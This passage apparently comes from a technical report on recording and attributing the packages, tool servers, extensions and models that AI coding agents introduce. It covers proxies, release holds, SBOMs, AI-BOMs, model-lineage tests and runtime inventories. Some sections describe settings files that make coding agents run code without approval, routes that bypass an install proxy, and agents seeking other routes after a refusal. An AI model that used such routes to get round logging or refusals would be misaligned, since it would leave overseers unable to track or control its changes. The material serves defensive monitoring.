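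Tool servers are often harder to track. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. A settings file contains either a command that starts the server on the user's machine or the address of a remote server. If the command doesn't specify a version, the package manager may fetch a newer release in a later session, and the settings file won't show the change. A remote server's owner can replace its code or tool descriptions at any time. The operator can detect changes to the descriptions by recording a digest of them at the start of each session, but this doesn't detect changes to the code.

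Guessed names are a risk for tool servers too. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a post on the Python community's forum, a volunteer describes an effort to protect likely server names on PyPI before attackers can take them. One reply suggests asking PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead.

Editor extensions come from their own marketplaces and often update automatically. In May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) reports 28 installs from Microsoft's marketplace and 41 downloads from Open VSX, another marketplace. The extension's own telemetry showed about 6,000 activations. One user can activate an extension several times, and Microsoft's figure may leave out updates, but the Nx team couldn't fully explain the gap. To find out whether it was affected, a company had to check its own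 machines for the version number.

Settings files can start programs before anyone types a prompt. Datadog Security Labs showed that once a user had marked a repository as trusted, its settings could make Codex or Claude Code run programs from the repository without a model reply or an approved command. Tenable warns that such files tend to pass code review because reviewers mistake them for ordinary developer settings. It describes attacks that put harmful code in these files rather than in the package, so deleting the package doesn't remove the code.

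Because these programs descend from the harness, a process log may also attribute their work to the agent, even if a colleague wrote the setting a year ago. The session's transcript may contain no tool call that explains the work. The engineer has to find out who wrote the setting, but many settings files are in the user's home folder, outside version control.

One easy remedy is for the harness to hash the skills, extensions, tool-server settings and startup settings at the start and end of each session, and log any differences. A change during session a1b2 might still be Ada's own edit to her settings, but the engineer has only one session to check.

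### Logging packages as they enter

An operator can create better records by making every install go through an internal registry or proxy, a server between the company's machines and the public registries. When session a1b2 starts, the harness gives its package manager a short-lived token for that session. The package manager sends the token with every request. The proxy checks the token, applies the company's rules, fetches the file if it doesn't already have a copy, and writes a log entry like this one:

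| Field | Example | Where the proxy gets it |
|---|---|---|
| time | 09:06 UTC, 1 December 2026 | Its own clock |
| session | a1b2 | The token |
| on behalf of | ada@example.com | The token |
| package | text-tools | The request |
| version | 2.1 | The request |
| digest | sha256: 9b74e1… | The file, which the proxy hashes itself |
| source | pypi.org | Its own settings |
| published | 12 November 2026 | The public registry |
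| hold | 7 days, ended 19 November | The company's rules |
| approved by | ben@example.com, 24 November | The company's approval system |
| result | Delivered | Its own response |

If someone later finds malware in text-tools 2.1, one search of this log returns every session that downloaded that version. The digest is needed to identify the exact file because two registries can offer different files under the same name and version.

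The entry still doesn't show who chose text-tools. It also doesn't show whether the agent asked for the package or another package needed it, because both kinds of request look the same to the proxy. Recording both kinds makes the log long. Bagmar and Saraf cite earlier research which found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 others. An engineer can use the manifest to identify the direct requests, then read the session's transcript to see whether Ada named the package.

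If a person had to approve all 80 packages, they would click through the approvals by reflex, which NIST warns about. It is more practical to require approval only the first time anyone at the company requests a package directly, and to rely on automatic checks and the hold for the rest.

### Holding new releases

A hold blocks a new release until it has been public for a set time, so researchers and scanners have a chance to find malware in it. The attack on Nx Console shows why the proxy should enforce the hold.

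The attack began a week before the malicious extension appeared, when a contributor to Nx ran a routine install in a project outside the company. In Hsu's account, no agent was involved. The project had a setting to make pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, refuse any release less than seven days old. But the project also required pnpm 10.14, and the setting works only in version 10.16 or later. Version 10.14 ignored the setting without a warning and installed a malicious TanStack package that was 77 minutes old. The package stole the contributor's GitHub credentials.

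Even a one-day hold would have been long enough, because the first advisory about the TanStack packages came out less than five hours after their release. Hsu advises teams to make builds fail on any version of pnpm older than 10.16. Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, says a newer release warns about settings that no version of pnpm recognises. The warning will catch misspellings, but it can't change how an old copy behaves. A proxy applies the same hold to every client, whatever its version, and its log records whether it did.

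A hold also delays security fixes. Nesbitt (2026) argues in *Unfinished Work in Package Security* that users need a reviewed way to exempt urgent fixes. The log should show who allowed each exception and why.

Holds can conflict with other safeguards for agents. Sharma and colleagues built a hook, also called YUL, that checks an agent's package choices before they reach the manifest. It blocks any version that isn't the latest and directs the agent to the latest one. With the hook, agents ended up on the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated Opus runs and 52 of 54 DeepSeek runs. But on the day of the Nx install, the latest release was the malicious one. An operator can keep both safeguards by having the hook query the proxy for the newest release that has passed the hold.

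The wording of a refusal can also affect how an agent responds. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek suspected that YUL's messages were an attempt to trick it, partly because its harness presented them as error messages with no named source. Claude Code attributes such messages to a hook, and Opus followed them without voicing suspicion. If a proxy returns only an unexplained error, an agent may reasonably try to get the package some other way.

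### What bypasses the proxy

The proxy can log only the requests that reach it. Several ordinary routes avoid it:

- **Local caches.** If an earlier session downloaded text-tools 2.1, the package manager may reuse that copy without contacting the proxy. The second session then has no log entry. Giving each session an empty cache solves this but makes installs slower.
- **Direct downloads.** An agent can install a package straight from a code repository, run a script from a website, or copy a library's source into the project.
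- **Other registries.** A project's settings can override the company's and send requests elsewhere.
- **Container images.** An image may already contain hundreds of packages. The proxy might log the image's digest, but not its contents.
- **Hosted builds.** GitHub's machines download build steps outside the company's network. Nesbitt notes that even a build step fixed to one exact version may fetch a script that its owner can change.
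- **Code that loads at runtime.** Nesbitt describes a 2023 attack on Ledger, a cryptocurrency company, in which applications fetched the latest version of a library each time they ran. Their developers never installed or approved the malicious version.

Blocking all other outgoing connections from the agent's machine closes most of the routes that start there, and the firewall logs each blocked attempt. The operator has to allow exceptions for the model provider, the code host and any remote tool servers. The code host is a particularly large exception because an agent that can download a repository can also install from it. The operator has to rely on the session log and the kernel's record of file writes to track those downloads.

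## Identifying models and their lineage

Agents can download models by many of the same routes as packages, but a model is harder to identify once it has arrived. It consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell where billions of numbers came from by reading them. Suppose Ada's agent has to summarise customer comments for the sales report, so it downloads a language model with seven billion weights from Hugging Face, a large hub for sharing models. An engineer who later finds the files on a server may want to know three things:

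- Are these exactly the weights that the company approved?
- Which earlier model did their developer start from?
- Who or what put them on the server?

A digest helps only with the question about approval. If the digest matches the one on the company's approved list, the files are the same. If it doesn't match, the engineer learns very little, because several ordinary operations change it:

| Operation | What it does to the model |
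|---|---|
| Conversion | Stores the weights in another file format |
| Quantisation | Rounds the weights so that each takes up less space |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on new examples |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models |

A converted copy of a model may behave exactly like the original and still have a different digest. If the company withdraws a model because of a flaw, a search for its digest will find exact copies but miss every quantised or fine-tuned version, and those probably have the flaw too.

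When an agent converts or quantises an approved model, the harness should record the model's digest before and after, along with the tool's name, version and settings. Another engineer can then often repeat the operation and check that it produces the same file. This rarely works for fine-tuning, because small differences between machines add up over a long training run.

### Signing a model

A signature can show who vouches for a model's files. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library that April. It developed the library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, as part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented the format behind it. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

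1. The tool lists every file in the model's folder and computes a digest of each one.
2. It writes the paths and digests to a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as covering all the files in the model's repository.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. According to OpenSSF, the publisher can use Sigstore's short-lived keys, a self-signed certificate or an ordinary pair of keys, and the format stays the same.
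4. The user's copy of the tool computes the digests again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

Identification should cover the whole model folder, because files other than the weights also affect the model's behaviour. Changing the settings or the tokenizer, which splits text into the units it reads, can change the model's answers. Some models also come with Python code that runs when a program loads them.

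IBM signs models in its Granite family. According to IBM's instructions, to verify a model the user has to name the expected signer, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and the check passes only if nobody has added, removed or changed any file except git's own. If Ada's agent saved a page of notes in the model's folder, the check would fail.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives one command for signing a model and another for verifying it. An operator should verify the model just before a program loads it. If the operator checks only after the download, an agent or a script could replace a file before the program loads the model.

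HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are "actively adopting" the standard, but some models on those sites may still be unsigned. For an unsigned model, the operator can create and sign its own manifest when someone approves the files. That signature shows which files the operator approved, but not who made them.

### Pinned revisions and declared parents

Hugging Face keeps each model in a git repository, so a model's name can refer to different files at different times. A script that loads a model by name alone gets the latest commit on the main branch, which may be newer than the one a person approved. The script can pin the approved version by specifying its full commit ID. A branch name or tag isn't enough, because a branch changes with each new commit and the repository's owner can move a tag to a different commit. The operator should also keep a copy of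 the files, since the owner may delete the repository.

A commit ID doesn't show which earlier model the developer started from. The hub has a base_model field for this, but Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that it is optional and that nobody verifies it. They counted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and cite a study by Horwitz and colleagues that found more than 60% of the hub's models had no documented parent.

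A model's written description, or model card, sometimes names the parent model when the metadata does not. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple method that ranks every model name in the card by order of appearance. The test covered 2,055 pairs of models with a recorded parent, after the benchmark's creators had removed the metadata field. The recorded parent was among the names in 54.3% of cases, and when it was, it nearly always came first. This measures how often the card agrees with the recorded parent, but both could be wrong.

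A hub may list a model's parent without recording whether the model is a fine-tuned or quantised version. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a classifier that fills in such missing fields with an accuracy of up to 98.9%. The classifier relies heavily on other metadata, so its predictions are useful for search but aren't independent evidence of how a model was made.

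None of these studies measured how often a declared parent is false, but developers have made false claims about a model's origins. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. An operator should record a declared parent as the uploader's claim until someone has tested it.

### Hosted models

When a model runs on a provider's servers, the operator has no files to hash and sees only a name. That name may be an alias that the provider points to a newer version from time to time. For example, a program might request "example-model" all year and get the provider's February version until August and a new one afterwards, with no change to the program's settings.

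A useful log entry includes the model requested and the model named in the reply, as in Agentic Process Evidence, along with the time. The operator's own software can make the two names differ, for example when a gateway switches to a second provider while the first is overloaded.

The model name in the reply is only the provider's statement. If the reply repeats the alias instead of naming a specific version, the log should list the exact version as unknown. Requesting a fixed version name is better where the provider offers one, although the provider may still change the hidden instructions or the hardware behind it. An operator can send the same test questions every day to check for changes, but different answers won't show what changed.

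### Comparing a model's answers with those of unrelated models

Statistical tests can provide evidence of a model's lineage when the metadata is missing or doubtful. The simplest ones need only the model's answers, so they also work on hosted models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour intact. A fine-tuned model should therefore agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models. The test works as follows:

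1. The tester picks random short prompts that have no obvious next word. "To be or not to" would be a poor choice, because almost every model continues it with "be".
2. The suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated control models each predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. For each of the other models, the tester calculates the share of prompts on which it and the suspect chose the same token.
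4. A z-test checks whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more than with each control.
5. The Holm–Bonferroni method adjusts the thresholds, because running many tests makes a chance result more likely. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 divided by the number of controls, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The tester concludes that the models are related only if every comparison passes.

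If the two agreement rates are μ and μᵢ, their average is p and the number of prompts is T, the usual formula is z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T). Suppose an engineer tests the model that Ada's agent downloaded on 1,000 prompts, and it agrees with the possible parent on 420 of them. The results for three controls might be:

| Control | Same token as the suspect | z | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
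| A | 310 of 1,000 | 5.11 | 0.0000002 | 0.0167 |
| B | 360 of 1,000 | 2.75 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| C | 380 of 1,000 | 1.83 | 0.034 | 0.05 |

For control C, the average rate is 0.40, so z = 0.04 / √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 1.83. All three p-values are below their thresholds, so the test classifies the suspect as derived from the possible parent. With the same rates on only 500 prompts, the p-value for control C would be 0.098 and the test would be inconclusive.

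The choice of controls matters even more. If a fourth model, unrelated to the suspect but trained on similar text, agreed with it on 430 prompts, the test would fail. Without that model among the controls, the engineer would have taken the same answers as evidence for the possible parent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two sets of models from Hugging Face. One had 10 original models and 100 derived ones, with one to four billion weights each. The other had 57 original models and 383 derived ones, all with fewer than a billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. They checked the labels in the second set less thoroughly, so some of the apparent errors there may be mistakes in the labels.

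On the second set, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of relationships found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of correct answers from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test also detects slight similarities between unrelated models. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct answers fell to 55% on the first set and below 10% on the second, which included specialised models for areas such as medicine and coding.

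### Several ancestors and different prompt formats

A model may have more than one ancestor. Ada's model, for example, might be a fine-tuned version of a model that was itself fine-tuned from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for all of a model's ancestors in a list of candidates. The method tests whether any candidate is unusually close to the model, removes the closest one if so, and repeats until no remaining candidate is unusually close. The removed candidates are the suspected ancestors.

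Qiu and colleagues built their tests from 455 models with up to three billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. They prove that the method includes every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but this guarantee holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. The method can't identify an ancestor that isn't among the candidates.

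Prompt formats are a more practical problem. Developers usually release an original model that continues whatever text it receives, and later a chat version that expects special formatting around each message. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. When they used each model in its recommended format, the test by Nikolić and colleagues scored a related pair higher than an unrelated pair 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they gave every model plain text, the figure rose to 99%. An engineer who runs that test should therefore use the same format for all the models, which may be impossible with a hosted chat service.

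Zhang and colleagues propose Stemma as an alternative. It selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the possible parent consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models seldom do. Correct answers would be poor evidence because many good models give them. Stemma runs each question four times with the options in a different order, then calculates how often the suspect makes the same mistakes as the possible parent. It scored 97% on the same measure across the 770 pairs, and detected 87.8% of related pairs with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms.

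Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces false matches in a large search. If an engineer compares one suspect model with 200 unrelated models, about two will appear to be related to it. It is safer to use the test to check a likely parent already identified from the model card or a download log.

Stemma still worked well when Zhang and colleagues changed the hidden instructions, the sampling settings or the documents supplied with each question. This makes it promising for hosted models, but building the question set requires the possible parent's internal scores for each answer, which many providers don't offer. A positive result also doesn't distinguish a model from its own fine-tuned versions, so it can't show whether an alias has moved to a newer version of the same model.

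### Comparing the weights

If the operator has both models' weights, comparing them is usually more reliable than comparing the models' answers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that CodeLlama's answers were less like Llama 2's than some unrelated models' answers were, even though Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further. Their tests on the weights identified the relationship easily.

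The tests rely on the order of a model's hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary, since shuffling the units and adjusting their connections to match would not change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so unit 17 in one model has no special similarity to unit 17 in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the units in the same order.

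Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit only once. They then measure the rank correlation between the orders of the paired units in the two models. With four units, a random pairing would give the same order in both models one time in 24. Real layers have thousands of units, so a close match by chance is practically impossible. The test gives an exact p-value for each layer, and a standard formula combines these into one result.

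Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama-7B design. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the computer to represent, while the unrelated pairs they report had ordinary p-values, such as 0.36. Two models that they trained on the same data from different random starting points also correctly came out as unrelated.

Anyone who shuffles the units can defeat this test. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a common conversion tool harmlessly reorders some rows of weights in Llama models, so a tester has to undo that change first. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test for models with shuffled units or different designs. It pairs up the two models' units twice, using two sets of signals that any shuffle should affect equally, and checks whether the pairings agree. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like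 valid p-values. It could also identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept when it made the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Neither test shows which model came first. Two models fine-tuned separately from the same original give a result that looks the same as for a parent and child. An engineer needs release dates or other records to work out the order.

Companies often train several sizes of a model separately but with similar methods, which is another source of confusion. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measure the overall size of the weights in each layer and check whether it rises and falls in the same pattern from layer to layer in two models. On more than 110 pairs, the similarity scores were lowest for unrelated models, higher for different sizes from one series, and highest for models with a shared original. Earlier methods often confused unrelated models with different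 sizes from one series.

### A practical scan, and what is in a merge

Bin Adil and Aamir combined several weight tests into a tool, modelDNA, that an operator can run without downloading the whole model. For a model of about 15 GB, it reads 100–300 MB in around two minutes and compares this sample with 37 original models. In tests, it correctly identified the parents of all 13 models whose publishers had documented them, and it raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The tests covered too few models to establish a low error rate for the hub as a whole.

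modelDNA can recognise many quantised copies. A copy of Mistral 7B with about four bits per weight had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. But at that precision, modelDNA can't tell a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. It also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

For merged models, modelDNA can estimate how much each parent contributed. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. If a merge is 60% model A and 40% model B, a weight of 0.5 in A and 1.0 in B becomes 0.7. The tool uses hundreds of thousands of such weights to find the best-fitting shares that add up to one. For Monarch-7B, it estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, and the published recipe was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

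These estimates depend on the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested another model, AlphaMonarch-7B, without its true parent on the list, the tool gave one of the model's grandparents a share of 0.44. The tool correctly did not label the model a merge, but the shares alone would have misled an engineer.

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without the scores of unrelated models. In a 2025 dispute over whether Huawei had derived its Pangu model from one of Alibaba's, which Huawei denied, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' weight patterns. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued over this number for days, until someone compared it with the 0.3–0.7 typical of unrelated models. A lineage record should therefore include the method, the candidate models and the scores of unrelated models, as well as the verdict.

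### Using the order of the training data

The developer of a model can also use the order of its training data as evidence of lineage. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models retain later training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and that traces of this difference remain after fine-tuning.

The developer takes a random sample of the training texts and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the training run. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the test works better if the developer first divides each probability by the probability an unrelated model assigns to the same text. If the developer shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model can't have learned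 the order, so any significant correlation is evidence that the suspect came from the developer's model. The test therefore doesn't need control models to estimate how similar unrelated models usually are.

The correlations are typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become clear over many texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most one in a hundred million in all but six cases. They also got low p-values when they could see only the suspect model's replies and had to estimate the probabilities, so a developer could use the test on a hosted model.

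Few operators can run the test themselves, because most developers don't publish their training data or its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

The test also uncovered an apparent error in a model's documentation. Pythia-2.8b-deduped was supposed to be trained on the deduplicated version of its dataset, but the results strongly suggest that its developers used the original version (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). A valid signature on the model wouldn't have revealed this, because the files could be exactly those that the developers released.

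### Heavy retraining and distillation

Further training weakens some tests much more than others, and it affects the tests on weights least. Zhu and colleagues still detected the relationship between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model, after 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2. The agreement test fails more easily, because enough retraining can make a model's answers no closer to its parent's than to a control's.

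The training-order test falls in between. Three of its six weaker results came from small Pythia models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting their original training text. Someone could hide a model's origin this way, but would end up with a worse model.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's abilities and faults without receiving any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent if the two models had different random starting points, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no comparison of weights can detect distillation. In a recall, a weight test that finds no link between a model and the withdrawn one therefore doesn't rule out that the model learned a fault from it through distillation.

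Even a test set labelled "distillation" may not measure whether a method can identify the teacher model. Zhang and colleagues include distilled models, but count each as a relative of the model its developer started from. One is a Mistral model trained on answers from a DeepSeek model, and Stemma is marked correct for linking it to Mistral. This shows that Stemma can recognise Mistral after distillation, but not that it can identify DeepSeek as the teacher.

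Newer methods try to identify the teacher directly. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found this quite difficult with only the finished student. It is easier with an earlier version of the student, because the tester can measure which teacher's answers the student has come to prefer since then. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a method that uses only current answers. Its tests included models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that other groups had then trained further. A teacher may have learned from another teacher, so a match with one candidate doesn't rule out an earlier source.

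### Who fetched the file

Even a perfect lineage test can't show whether a person or an agent put a model on the server. If Ada and her agent download the same revision, both copies have the same digest, signature and ancestors. The hub's download folder on the server may show the repository and commit ID, but not who downloaded the model.

The evidence has to come from the download itself. The proxy described in the section on packages can log model downloads too, as long as requests to the hub pass through it. The operator can then combine its log with the other results in one record:

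| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Repository and commit | example-org/summary-7b, commit 7d41c0… |
| Manifest digest | sha256: 5be0a2… |
| Signer | models@example.org |
| Declared parent | example-base-7b, according to the model card |
| Lineage test | Consistent with example-base-7b; 37 candidates, 2 December 2026 |
| Downloaded by | Session a1b2, on behalf of Ada |
| Chosen by | The agent; Ada had asked for "a small summarising model" |
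| Approved by | Ben, for this manifest digest only |

An AI-BOM, covered in the next section, can list the model but needs a link to this record to show who chose it. The link is also useful for models found long after a session, like the checkpoint OpenAI found, described in a later section.

It can be harder to tell who chose a model than who downloaded it. If Ada asks for Mistral 7B and her agent picks one of several quantised copies, the agent chose the file, just as it chooses a package version when she doesn't specify one. If Ada downloads a model by hand in May and her agent finds the saved copy in December, the model is human-configured, and the agent's decision to use it is a separate change.

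If an agent fine-tunes or merges models itself, the new file may never have been on a hub, and no public list will contain its digest. A weight test can still identify the parent models, but only the session log can connect the file to the agent. Without that log, an engineer might establish that the file is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and still have to class it as unattributed.

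## Runtime inventories and comparison with approved configuration

An engineer can trace a package or test a model's lineage only after finding it. To find what agents have added to a live system, the operator needs a list of everything running and a list of everything approved.

### Why a build-time list goes out of date

Most SBOMs describe a program as it was when someone built it. Suppose Ada's company builds its sales-report service on Monday and lists its 60 packages in an SBOM. On Tuesday, an agent investigating an error in the live service opens a shell in the container and installs text-tools 2.1. The SBOM still describes Monday's build correctly and its signature is still valid, but searching the company's SBOMs for text-tools won't find this service. Engineers call this difference between the running system and its declared state "drift".

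The company could prevent this install by making the container's files read-only, so that changing them requires a new build. An agent could still save a model to an attached disk or add a plugin to a database that the service reads.

SBOM formats can represent a running system, but the operator still has to collect the data for the SBOM. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* defines an "operations" phase for inventory that is running and a "discovery" phase for services found by observing the network.

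### Whether an SBOM can identify the agent

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated its guidance on SBOMs in July with agencies from 13 other countries. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the tool that generated it and the stage of development it covers. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies and digest, and the method used to compute the digest. No field records who or what added the component. For text-tools, the producer field would name the group of volunteers who wrote it.

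The two most common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Neither SPDX's core model nor CycloneDX's top-level structure has a dedicated field for the agent that introduced a component. Several fields come close:

| Field | What it records | Possible value for text-tools |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX: originatedBy | Where or whom the component came from | The volunteers |
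| SPDX: suppliedBy | Who distributed it | PyPI |
| SPDX: createdBy | Who or what created the entry | Ada's company |
| CycloneDX: formulation | How someone built, tested or deployed the component | The steps of the install |
| CycloneDX: citations | Who supplied the information in a particular field | The scanner that found the package |
| CycloneDX: properties | Any name and value | The session ID |

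SPDX (2024) also has a "SoftwareAgent" type, for a program with authority to act on a system. An operator can use it to record an AI agent as the originator of a file the agent wrote. This doesn't work for the text-tools package, because the agent selected it but didn't write it.

A custom property is the simplest solution. In CycloneDX, the entry for text-tools might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
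  "name": "text-tools",
  "version": "2.1",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "example:origin", "value": "agent-introduced" },
    { "name": "example:session", "value": "a1b2" }
  ]
}
```

Other companies' software will probably ignore these properties unless everyone agrees on the names. CycloneDX has a public register for property names, but registration is optional.

### What AI-BOMs add

Since version 3.0, released in April 2024, SPDX has supported AI-BOMs, which also list models and datasets. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the SPDX AI profile covers a model's identifiers, versions, licences, architecture, training, limitations and risks. A separate profile covers datasets. OWASP added AI support to CycloneDX in June 2023. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and a model card for details such as the model's task, training data and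 performance.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI-BOMs in May. They include each model's producer, digest and lineage, such as the earlier model that its developers fine-tuned. Lineage would help people find fine-tuned copies of a recalled model. The group considered a separate element for the system's level of autonomy, which could help people assess the damage from a compromise, but decided against it. None of the elements covers who or what put a model into the system.

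Few tools can produce a standard AI-BOM automatically, according to *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026), which presents one that generates SPDX 3.0 files. Users can add collectors to it for particular AI frameworks.

Several proposals would describe the agents themselves:

- *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an "agent bill of materials" that includes system prompts, initial memory and tool servers. It is a concept without a prototype.
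- *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes listing the tools, data, credentials and approvals that an agent has, while existing SBOMs and AI-BOMs continue to list packages and models.
- OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* is an unfinished specification for listing agents in a standard SBOM format.

An engineer could use any of these to find out what an agent was able to change, but not what it did change. CycloneDX 2.0 may be more useful for identifying the actual changes. OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* scheduled it for autumn 2026, with approval by the standards body Ecma expected in December. The new version will record an agent's permissions and observed behaviour, and attribute each finding to a tool and a responsible party. An agent will be able to write the record itself when it delivers its work, but a record written that way would need an independent check.

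SPDX is also expanding to cover services and operations. The first candidate for version 3.1, released in January, includes both but is only for testing (SPDX, 2026). *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists agentic AI security among the topics for the second candidate.

### Tools that observe a running system

Operators usually combine several inventory tools, because each covers a different part of the system.

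**Processes and libraries.** On Linux, a tool can read /proc to find each process's program file and the shared libraries loaded into its memory, then hash those files. This shows what is in use at that moment, which may differ from what is on disk. If an update replaces a library, a process that started earlier keeps using the old copy, and the kernel marks that copy as deleted. Libraries written in Python, such as text-tools, won't appear because Python usually reads a module and closes the file. The list also omits programs that have already finished, so the operator needs a record of events, such as the eBPF tracing described earlier, to catch them.

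**Files changed in a container.** A container has a read-only image and a writable layer on top. The command `docker diff` takes a container's name and lists the files that differ from the image. On Ada's service, part of the output might be:

```
C /etc/sales/settings.toml
A /usr/local/lib/python3.13/site-packages/text_tools/core.py
```

In the command's output, "C" means changed and "A" means added. The output doesn't show who changed a file or when, and it leaves out attached disks. Removing the container deletes its writable layer, so the operator has to run the command first.

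**Image digests.** The software that runs containers can report the digest of the image each one started from. The digest covers all of the image's files and default settings, so a match with the approved digest shows that the container started from the approved image. A digest is better evidence than a tag such as "latest", which someone can move to another image. But it doesn't reflect later changes to the container, so it would still match after an agent installed software there.

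**Integrity measurement.** Linux can keep a log of the files it executes, using a feature called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). With a suitable policy, it works like this:

1. Before a program runs, the kernel computes a digest of its file.
2. The kernel adds the digest and the file's path to a log.
3. It sends a digest of the log entry to the machine's security chip, called a TPM. The chip joins this digest to the value in one of its registers, hashes the result and stores it as the new value: new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ entry digest).
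4. A checker on another machine asks the chip to sign the current value. The checker then repeats the calculation from the log and compares the results.

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so if someone deletes a log entry, the results won't match. The log also includes programs that ran for only a second or whose files have since been deleted.

IMA covers scripts less well. A common policy measures programs, libraries and any file that the administrator account reads. If an ordinary user runs `python3 report.py`, the log contains python3 but not report.py. Standard entries also leave out the user, the parent process and the session, so the log can show that a program ran but not that an agent started it.

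**Host queries.** osquery is an open-source tool that presents information about a machine as database tables. An engineer can use one query to list packages, accounts, scheduled jobs or editor extensions on thousands of machines. This query lists the Python packages in one project's folder:

```sql
SELECT name, version, path
FROM python_packages
WHERE directory = '/srv/sales/venv/lib/python3.13/site-packages';
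```

osquery can run a query on a schedule and log only the rows that appeared or disappeared, so a new package would show up as an added row. By default, the package query searches the host's standard folders and misses packages in containers or project folders. Scheduled queries also miss anything that an agent adds and removes between two runs.

**Admission checks.** Many operators run containers with Kubernetes, which manages them across a group of machines called a cluster. When Kubernetes receives a request to start a container, it can send the request, including the account, image and settings, to an admission check. The check can verify the image's signature and attestations, then allow or refuse the container. If the agent has its own account, operators can use the cluster's audit log to identify which agent made the request. The check should also replace any tag with a digest, in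 case someone moves the tag to another image before the machine downloads the original.

An admission check that covers only new containers doesn't detect packages that an agent installs after startup. It also misses containers that a machine starts from its own local files. Some operators configure Kubernetes to allow every request when the check is unavailable.

**Models, agents and tool servers.** Scanners can find likely models, agents and tool servers by searching disks for common model formats, reading agents' settings files, and looking for network connections to model providers. They can miss a model that has an unusual file name or is stored inside a larger file. A settings file may also name models that the agent has never used. The scanner in Firmis' *CycloneDX BOM Reference*, for example, lists models by the names in agents' settings. To compare a local model with the approved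 list, the operator also needs the model's digest.

### The comparison

With an inventory and an approved declaration, an operator can sort the components in four steps:

1. List what is running and compute a digest of each item. For an account, record the ID and permissions instead.
2. Look up each digest in the declaration. A match shows that someone approved exactly this component. The declaration should also record who chose the component, since approval doesn't change its class.
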